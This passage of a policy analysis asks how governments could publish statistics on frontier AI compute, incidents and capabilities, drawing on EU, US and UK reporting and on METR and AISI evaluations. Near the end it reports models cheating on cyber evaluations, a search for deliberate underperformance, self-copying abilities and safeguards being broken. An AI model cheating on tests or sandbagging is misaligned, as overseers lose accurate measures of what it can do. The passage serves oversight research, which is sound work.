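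The main argument for secrecy here is that it encourages companies to be candid. A company that expects trouble over a bad test result has a reason not to run the test. Mulani and Whittlestone therefore suggested that officials commit in advance to how they would use the information, and perhaps protect companies from legal liability. They also feared that compulsory or duplicate reporting might reduce the amount and quality of the information companies shared.

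*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out in more detail who should see which information. Three of its ten authors were Google DeepMind staff or did the work there, so some of them knew a developer's worries at first hand.

| Information | Government | Developers that also report | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs, model design, computing power and use | Yes | No | No |
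| Safety tests, incidents, near misses and dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards, security and internal checks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers would receive information only if they contributed some, which would give each a reason to join. An incident report would describe what went wrong without revealing the model's design. A developer could send its most dangerous findings only to the government agencies that needed them.

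Kolt and colleagues say developers hold back because of trade secrets, reputation, legal liability, and the fear of disclosing while competitors stay silent. They propose a remedy for each. The tiers protect trade secrets. Anonymous reports protect reputations, at least among other developers and experts, though readers may be able to guess the company from the tests it ran. A law could shield companies from liability for what they report. To discourage competitors from staying silent, each developer could put down a deposit, returned in instalments as long as it took part in good faith.

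The tiers are harder to apply than they look in the table. A technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more capable, so it could belong in either tier. Misreporting is a bigger problem, because only officials and other participants can see the reports and catch false ones. Kolt and colleagues recommend legal penalties and independent auditors, which would make the scheme much less like a voluntary exchange of confidential information.

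### The security argument

In Washington the case for confidentiality also involves China. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, but they would submit their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally to the Commerce Department in confidence. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

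Fist and colleagues accept a narrow version of the security argument. They generally favour publication but would exempt some breakthroughs that foreign companies don't yet understand, because these are crucial to America's strategic lead. This exemption would apply much more easily to technical secrets than to a yearly count of incidents.

Confidential reporting also carries a security risk, because an office that held every developer's training plans would be an obvious target for spies. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a small unit with strict security was unlikely to leak, but they were writing about a pilot with three staff.

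Anthropic gave a different reason for secrecy when it defended its redactions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If faster progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it adds to the danger. He also called the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

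Some people respond to the same fear by favoring more openness. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which everyone could see roughly anything that one AI researcher can see. Governments could then spot dangerous work and agree to ban it. But the plan depends on the United States and China regulating AI together, and without such a deal, McCandlish's worry about rivals remains.

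Advocates of a public body have a good answer to the argument about candour, which is that statistics offices routinely collect confidential returns and publish only totals. Disclosure control rules stop those totals from revealing any one company's or person's figure. Officials could read each incident report in full while the public saw only that there had been 14 that quarter. This works less well for computing power, which is why the sample release left out that total. It also does little to encourage candour from a company that fears the regulator more than the press.

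California's anonymised summaries of incident reports, due from 2027, may provide some evidence. If developers' reports become shorter or rarer after the first summary, that would support the view that they report candidly only in confidence. If the reports stay as full as before, that would greatly weaken the argument for keeping even the totals secret.

### Knowledge without votes

The argument that publishing figures would change little starts with how much people already know. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement*, note that more than 1,300 employees of America's frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. Voters are worried too. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans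 want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

Judging by Wiblin's account of Congress after the November 2026 elections, quarterly statistics seem unlikely to win enough votes to override a presidential veto of an AI bill, though he doesn't argue against statistics. He thinks a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but a veto is the harder problem. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 House members, so even if all of them voted together, they would need 11 Republican senators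 and up to 40 House Republicans.

People with different politics also blame Congress. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of "complete congressional dysfunctionalism", as quoted in the institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* (2026). In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls for a special committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research.

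An agency may be willing to act but lack the legal power. Kolt and colleagues wanted reports to go only to agencies with the authority and resources to act on them, and they warned that some agencies would have neither. A regulator that learns of a dangerous model can do little if it has no power to delay the model's release.

The reaction to METR's findings in November is some evidence against this view. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, since company insiders had been warning publicly for some time, but he noted that the report had changed many forecasts and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, at or below the bottom of METR's range. So even well-informed people had not fully believed the warnings until someone published a figure. But forecasts are much easier to change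 than votes, so better evidence against this view would be a law or a company decision that followed a published figure after warnings alone had failed.

Figures can also matter because someone has already tied a decision to them. Fist and colleagues want the government to set thresholds for when automated research becomes dangerous, and to shift companies' effort towards safer work once they cross one. Nobody can apply such a threshold without an agreed measurement. Anthropic's own safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after METR's report appeared that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. She would have had much less evidence for this without METR's estimate, though her comment didn't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

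Congress may also find it easier to agree on collecting data than on most other measures. Wiblin lists mandatory incident reporting to Congress and whistleblower protection among the measures that might win enough bipartisan support to survive a veto. Congress could require these reports without settling whether to slow AI down, and a statistics office could later turn them into a public count of incidents.

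## Whether computing power can be counted

Computing power is probably the easiest part of frontier AI for a government to measure. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023) asked the British government to consider making AI companies report very large training runs. It argued that computing hardware, unlike data or algorithms, is "centralised, easily quantified, and hard to duplicate". "Easily quantified" is roughly true for a developer, which can work out how much computing power it used from its own records, but everyone else has to estimate the amount.

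### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model. Each token of training text passes through the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, so the total is roughly six operations per parameter for every token:

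C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the model in this example had a trillion parameters but used only 100 billion for each token, an analyst who entered the full trillion would get 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times too high and would wrongly put the model over California's threshold.

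The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H is each chip's peak speed, U is utilisation (the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice) and L is the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, the run would pass the EU's threshold in less than three days.

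Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large training runs. In this example, that range alone would put the answer between 2.3 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI therefore prefers to work from the model when it has enough information.

### How wrong an outside estimate can be

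Either method needs figures that leading developers used to publish more often. In 2020 OpenAI wrote that training its image model iGPT-L had taken the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed a number format and 30% utilisation to estimate the total at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI disclosed no such details for GPT-4, so Epoch AI had to estimate from secondhand reports how long the training took and which chips it used.

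Epoch AI labels its estimates by how uncertain they are. The ranges are meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. This is what each would mean for an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP:

| Label | Possible error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 4 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 3.9 × 10^23 to 3.7 × 10^26 |

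Even the narrowest range is too wide to show whether the model is above the EU's threshold. The widest range runs from about 4% of that threshold to well over California's threshold. The label describes the least certain of three figures (training compute, model size and dataset size), so Epoch AI may know the training compute more precisely than the label suggests.

These errors also affect counts of models. The EU uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this threshold and another 126 that might be above it. The true number could have been more than 60% higher than the confirmed one.

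Outside estimates are better for long trends than for short ones. Epoch AI's database has more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950. Errors by a factor of three or even ten matter less when training compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, but they would hide the change from one quarter to the next.

When Epoch AI knows almost nothing about how a developer trained a model, it can estimate the computing power used by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose computing power is known. The estimate will be too high if the developer has found a more efficient training method. Epoch AI warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how computing power affects test scores, because the estimates are derived from those scores. If a public body relied on them, its statistics on computing power would be a second measure of capability.

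Companies can estimate computing power much more accurately from their own records. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines let AI developers use any method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. For a reported figure of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value should lie between 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.56 × 10^25. A few models would still fall too close to the threshold to classify with certainty, but a public series could show real changes from year to year.

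### What a count of training compute leaves out

An accurate count still needs a definition of training. The Commission's general rule is to include all computing power that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it makes exceptions:

| Developers must count | Developers need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Private synthetic data, including what they discard | Synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
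| Training of any models merged into the new one | Training of a larger model whose outputs teach the new one |
| Any other computing that directly updates the model | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the computing power used to generate all 100.

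The definition matters more now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained on the attempts that score well. Suppose the model in the first example generated 20 trillion tokens of attempts and was trained on 2 trillion of them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the attempts would use 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the training would use another 1.2 × 10^24. An analyst who knew only the amount of text in the original training run would miss about 30% of the total.

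The Commission's general rule would cover this work but not the training of any separate model that scores the attempts. Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column from its main figure. The Commission and Epoch AI could therefore publish different numbers for the same model without either making a mistake.

Distillation creates a bigger gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent", and the student gains some of the parent's abilities with little compute. Suppose the parent took 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 100 billion parameters per token. If it generates 2 trillion tokens for a student with 20 billion parameters, generating them takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP and training the student takes 2.4 × 10^23. The developer would report 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 0.2% of the parent's training compute and far below the EU's threshold.

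The Commission also excludes experiments that improve a model only through what the researchers learn. For example, a developer might do thousands of small training runs to find a better method before using it in one large run. Excluding these experiments is reasonable for classifying a model, but a government that wanted to know how much computing power goes into AI research would have to count them.

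Training counts also leave out inference, the computing that happens when people use a model. Developers can often get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, with no extra training. If customers put a trillion tokens a day through the 100-billion-parameter model, inference would use about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day and would match the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP used in training after 60 days.

Even a FLOP isn't quite a fixed unit, because operations vary in numerical precision and the Commission and Epoch AI count them all equally. Many AI chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit could roughly double its count with the same chips and training time.

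The Commission accepts that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. It is still a useful measure of the resources a company put into a model, as long as readers don't treat it as a measure of what the model can do.

### Counting chips, power or spending instead

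A government could avoid most of these definitions by measuring a company's total computing capacity, which covers training, experiments and inference together. It could also get much of the information from businesses other than the developers.

| Measure | Possible sources | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | Chip makers, cloud companies, customs records | Doesn't show who is using the chips or for what |
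| Data-centre power | Operators and electricity suppliers | Mixes AI with other work; newer chips do more per watt |
| Spending | Company accounts | Prices change, and rented chips can appear in two companies' accounts |

Epoch AI's method estimates a data centre's power use from the chips it holds. An Nvidia H100 chip uses up to 700 watts. The rest of the server multiplies that by about 1.82, and cooling and other losses in an efficient data centre multiply it by about another 1.08. If the 100,000 chips in the hardware example were H100s, they would need about 138 megawatts. An official who knew a data centre's power use and which chips it held could estimate its capacity without the developer's help. The official couldn't tell from the power use whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' requests.

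Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues also wanted cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, as banks do with account holders. A statistics office could compare those records with what the developers reported, much as trade statisticians compare one country's exports with another's imports. This would not work for a company that owns its data centres, but a comparison with chip makers' sales records might.

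Total capacity is probably the better headline figure for tracking how fast the industry is growing. Training compute is more useful for deciding which models deserve attention, because nobody can tell from a count of chips which models were trained on them.

### The American reporting rule

The United States has already come close to collecting this data every quarter. In 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or had very large computing clusters. The order set the general threshold for models at 10^26 operations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting system that September.

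The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report what they had done during the quarter and what they planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent them more detailed questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. Owners of large clusters would have had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

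A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed. This requirement would have been particularly useful to statisticians, because officials could have distinguished a company with nothing to report from one that had stopped reporting.

But the rule was not designed to produce public statistics. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that matter for national defence, and the Bureau promised to keep the reports confidential. The Bureau could have published totals only after deciding that they would not reveal any individual company's information.

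The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, thought the quarterly schedule might be too slow. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended extra reports for sudden breakthroughs between quarters. IAPS also wanted the Bureau to share safety information with other organisations that needed it. Extra reports would help an agency that has to respond to danger, but a statistical series depends mainly on the regular ones.

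The rule's entry in AGORA (2024), a Georgetown University database of AI policies, lists it as never enacted or finalised, based on a copy from that November. Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls it "now-repealed". The United States therefore has one survey, whose results the public has not seen, and no series. The lack of a series has little to do with the technical problems. A reporting system that relies on an executive order can end when the president changes.

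### The EU's notifications and its missing list

The EU's reporting duty is in legislation, which is harder to reverse. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. It should make its first estimate before the main training run begins, because it has to plan the computing power by then. The notification must give the training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer estimated it.

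A statistics office would want almost exactly this information. According to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission receives it through a confidential system. To prepare the guidelines, the Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), coordinated outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 on how to classify models. One of their six reports dealt with compute thresholds.

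Part of the information is supposed to become public. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, says the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's highest-risk class. The Commission does not appear to have published that list. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that, around the start of enforcement in August, the Commission did publish a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content.

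A lack of notifications may not explain the delay. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that its AI Office has been receiving information from developers since 2025. But an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger developers had been hesitant to share it, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A month earlier, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had reported from an internal document that the Commission was giving lower priority to the criteria for designating such models.

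On 29 August the Commission used its new powers to send its first formal requests for information, some about safety and security, but did not name the recipients, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If large developers were holding back because nobody could fine them, the notifications should now become more complete.

Even a complete list would not show how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can add a model that has not passed it. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The law requires the Commission to publish a list of models but not their training compute.

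Another drawback of the threshold for statistics is that more models pass any fixed number of FLOP every year as computing power gets cheaper. Epoch AI warned that the count could rise so fast that the threshold becomes hard to use as a regulatory test within a few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data to forecast the number of models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP up to 2028. A statistics office could publish counts above several fixed thresholds to show growth, along with the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest to show how many developers were keeping up.

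### Energy surveys and national computing capacity

Governments have made more progress measuring data-centre energy use, mostly because they need to plan electricity grids. EU rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year. The reports go into a European database, and the public can see only aggregate figures. In the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated, partly from equipment shipments, that data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity.

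None of these figures separates frontier AI from video streaming or office software. Asking on the European form for the number and type of AI chips would help more than measuring electricity more precisely. The Commission could link energy use to particular models, but Bertuzzi reported that it had also given lower priority to the method for estimating a model's energy consumption.

The OECD has tried to measure countries' computing capacity. Its 2023 blueprint for national AI computing plans found that governments lacked good data on what they had and needed, partly because the same machines often do AI and other work. The OECD has since mapped where the large cloud companies offer AI chips for rent. This shows what businesses can rent nearby, but it leaves out the chips that companies keep for themselves, which matters a great deal for frontier AI. A country's total is also a poor guide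 to who benefits, since a data centre in Ireland may be working for customers in Germany or training a model for a company in California.

### Publishing totals without exposing a company

If a law gave a statistics office accurate reports from every developer, the office could fairly safely publish the number of released models above each computing-power threshold, because developers announce their releases anyway. Total computing power is more sensitive, so the office would need to apply disclosure control.

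Statisticians have a standard test for this. The company best placed to work out the largest company's figure is usually the second largest, because it can subtract the most from the total. What remains is the largest company's figure plus everyone else's, and the smaller companies' figures hide the exact amount. Under a 10% rule, the total is safe to publish only if the smaller companies together have at least 10% of what the largest has:

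T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.1 × x₁

T is the total, x₁ is the largest company's figure and x₂ is the second largest's. Take two imaginary industries:

| Companies' computing power | Total | What is left after the two largest | 10% of the largest | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 25, 15, 6 and 4 | 100 | 25 | 5 | Yes |
| 60, 35 and 3 | 98 | 3 | 6 | No |

In the industry with five companies, the second largest can subtract its own 25 from the total of 100 and learn that the largest has no more than 75. That is 50% above the true figure of 50, so the company learns little. In the industry with three companies, the second largest can subtract its own 35 from the total of 98 and learn that the largest has no more than 63, which is only 5% above the true figure of 60.

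So leaving total computing power out of the sample release was cautious, and might be unnecessary if the industry had enough large companies. But the rule can make a total seem safer to publish than it is, because it assumes that the smaller companies' figures are secret. If the companies with 15, 6 and 4 published theirs, the second largest company could work out the largest one's figure exactly. With good outside estimates it could come close, and a cloud company already knows how many chips it rents to a developer.

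Breaking the total down by country creates more risk. If the office published a world total and a figure for every country except one, anyone could find the missing figure by subtraction. To prevent this, the office would have to withhold the figure for at least one more country, and possibly several.

When a total fails the test, the office could publish a range. If it reported the total of 98 as "between 50 and 150", the second-largest company would learn only that the others had between 15 and 115. But the total could double from 70 to 140 without changing the published range. Wide ranges are less of a problem for computing power than for most statistics, because it has grown so quickly that even a rough series would show the trend.

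Delaying publication doesn't prevent the subtraction, but it makes the result less useful to a rival. It also makes the statistic less useful to everyone else, because figures published a year late would often describe computing power used for models that newer ones had overtaken.

An index would show growth in computing power without revealing the total. The first quarter would be set at 100. If the largest company in the three-company industry grew from 60 to 80 while the others didn't grow, the index would rise to about 120 in the next quarter. The second-largest company would know that the growth wasn't its own. If it could guess the original total from public estimates, it would also know roughly how much its rival had added. An index works best when several companies are growing at once.

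The office could also ask for consent. In the three-company industry, the second-largest company would have to agree as well as the largest, because the largest could subtract its own 60 from the total and learn that the second largest had at most 38, within 9% of the true 35. Either company could change its mind after a bad quarter, so it would be better to get their consent for several years at a time.

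## Whether capability can be published as a series over time

Confidentiality is less of a problem for capability than for computing power, because anyone who can use a model can test it and publish the score. Keeping the measurement the same for years is harder. Models soon complete nearly every task in a given test, and if statisticians then add harder tasks, they can't compare the new scores directly with the old ones. The UK's AISI has come closest of any government body to publishing a regular series.

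### AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It began publishing them because it thought people needed accessible data on such a fast-moving technology. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out on 18 December 2025 and drew on research on more than 30 models. Its stated aim was to "promote a shared understanding" among governments, industry and the public. AISI also expected the government to use the findings in policy decisions and in its work with developers.

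The research covered six areas:

- cyber security, such as finding and exploiting flaws in code
- chemistry and biology, including writing laboratory instructions and solving problems in experiments
- autonomy, meaning software engineering and simplified AI research without human help
- abilities a model would need to escape human control, such as copying itself to other computers
- safeguards, or how hard it is to make a model break its developer's rules
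- effects on society, such as political persuasion and emotional dependence.

These were some of the main results:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take a human over an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on self-copying tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
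| Score on biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |
| Time an expert needed to break safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues (2025), in the PDF version of *Frontier AI Trends Report*, give the exact figure for the software tasks as 42%.

Some of these results need context. AISI made the biology questions difficult, and experts with PhDs or similar experience scored only 38%. The best model scored 60% higher than that, or about 61%, so it still missed nearly four marks in ten. The self-copying figure covers 11 of the 20 tasks in AISI's benchmark, all of them simplified. The safeguards figure compares two models and isn't an industry average. AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested.

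AISI usually had a model attempt each task ten times, then averaged the tasks' success rates to get a score. The standard error was the spread of those success rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With 50 tasks and a spread of 40 percentage points, for example, it would be 40/√50, or about 6 points. AISI warned readers not to make much of small differences.

AISI's charts show the best result so far, so the lines can never fall. This is reasonable for tracking the frontier, but it tends to make the latest point slightly too high, because the best of many scores is often partly due to luck.

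AISI left out the names of the models and companies, the details of high-risk tasks and some of its methods. It withheld the task details to prevent misuse, and said it wanted to illustrate trends rather than compare companies. Without the names, nobody outside AISI can repeat a test to check the score.

A statistics office would also have to settle on consistent definitions before anyone could compare one edition with the next. AISI's summary describes an apprentice as someone with less than a year of experience, but its glossary gives one to three years. AISI says expert tasks typically require more than ten years of experience, but the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives this as "up to 10 years".

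AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, and the UK government described the report as "now becoming a regular publication". By late November 2026 AISI had listed no second edition among its posts, though a yearly report would not yet have been late. It had kept publishing separate findings, including an updated estimate of how fast cyber capabilities are growing.

### How a time horizon works

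AISI's cyber estimate uses METR's time horizon. Percentage scores are hard to interpret because they depend on how difficult the testers made the tasks. METR's method measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled human:

1. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, or ask experts to estimate the times.
2. A model attempts every task, usually more than once.
3. A statistician fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
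4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate.

The curve has this form:

p(t) = σ(β × log₂(H / t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and H is the 50% horizon. The slope β measures how sharply p falls each time the task length doubles. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, as in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek.

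Suppose H is four hours and β is 0.6. To find the 80% horizon, the statistician needs the number that σ turns into 0.8, which is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Each halving of the task length adds 0.6, so it takes 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, halvings to get there. Halving four hours 2.3 times gives about 48 minutes. The same curve gives these predictions:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
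| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% reliability would reach 99% only on tasks that take a human about 70 seconds, so it can't be left to do just any four-hour job. The gap between horizons also depends heavily on the slope. If β were 1.2, the 80% horizon would be about 1 hour 48 minutes, with the 50% horizon still at four hours. A publisher should therefore give at least two horizons.

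Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review found people had often misread METR's chart. AISI tried to prevent this in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by stating one result in full, in a form that is accurate but hard to fit in a headline. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as those tasks resembled the ones in its tests.

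### One official figure and its revisions

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its internal estimate was down to 4.7 months. To convert a doubling time of d months into yearly growth, raise 2 to the power 12/d:

- At 8 months, task length grows by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times a year.
- At 4.7 months, it grows by 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9 times a year.

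A horizon of 16 minutes would grow in two years to about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

By the time AISI published the 4.7-month figure in May, it had tested two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI said it didn't know whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

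A government department that had planned around the November figure would want to know why it changed so much. Part of the reason may be that the two estimates start at different dates. The chart behind the eight-month figure goes back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. AISI had also labelled eight months as an upper bound in the body of the Trends Report, but not in its summary.

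Other researchers' estimates also depend on the starting date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the safety research firm Lyptus Research ran a similar study with ten security professionals. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's data on software tasks, excluding Mythos Preview.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
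|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber (November 2025) | From early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber (February 2026) | From late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, cyber | From 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, cyber | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software | From late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The estimates that start in 2024 are fairly similar, which is good evidence that growth sped up. But the difference between AISI's first figure and Lyptus's second mostly reflects the different periods they cover. Statisticians avoid this problem with inflation by always quoting the change over the past 12 months. An AI series could do the same, though only a handful of models might advance the frontier in a year, so the figure would be volatile.

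AISI recalculated its February estimate leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. The estimate therefore depended little on any one model, but the data on the tasks were weaker. AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few people had attempted those.

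### How tests wear out

Those six long tasks are no longer much use for measuring the best models. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task took 12 hours. If a model hardly ever fails, the curve never drops to 80% within the range of the tests, so estimating the horizon requires guesswork about longer tasks. AISI could still say that the horizon was long, but it had little idea of the actual length.

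METR ran into the same limit. By May 2026 it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had, and in June it said that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented results from an updated set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), but warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take humans far longer than the old ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would be about tenfold growth a year.

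Timing experts on longer tasks takes many hours of work. If three experts each spent 40 hours on each of 20 tasks, that would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of one person's full-time work. At METR's latest estimate of how fast the length of tasks models can handle is growing, testers would need tasks twice as long less than four months later. They will probably have to rely more on estimated times, which weakens the method's main advantage, its link to real human work.

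Errors in the method matter less when the quantity being measured grows quickly. In March 2026 METR fixed a problem in its model, which cut the horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%. An error of that size would be disastrous in the consumer price index, but when the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% cut is equivalent to less than six weeks of progress. A user who wants to know roughly how fast AI is advancing could accept that, as long as the publisher explained the revision.

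Faulty tasks are harder to correct afterwards. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can push scores up. Nobody knows how large this second error is for each model, so we can't assume the two cancel out.

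Scores also depend on the software around a model, which lets it use tools and manage its memory. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models, but someone who wants to know what OpenAI's customers might achieve could reasonably prefer the higher one. A series that switched from the lower score to the higher one would rise by about 37 points without any change in the model.

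Models can also cheat, and a model that finds a shortcut to the answer gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model could also score too low by deliberately doing badly. For its Trends Report, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests for models reasoning about doing this. It found none, although its method could have missed a model that didn't write down its reasoning. Somebody has to read the records for both problems before publishing a score, which adds time and cost to every release.

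### Tests and real work

Even a perfectly maintained test covers only some kinds of work. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark. Developers can also use such tasks to train models, so models may improve faster on them than on other work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

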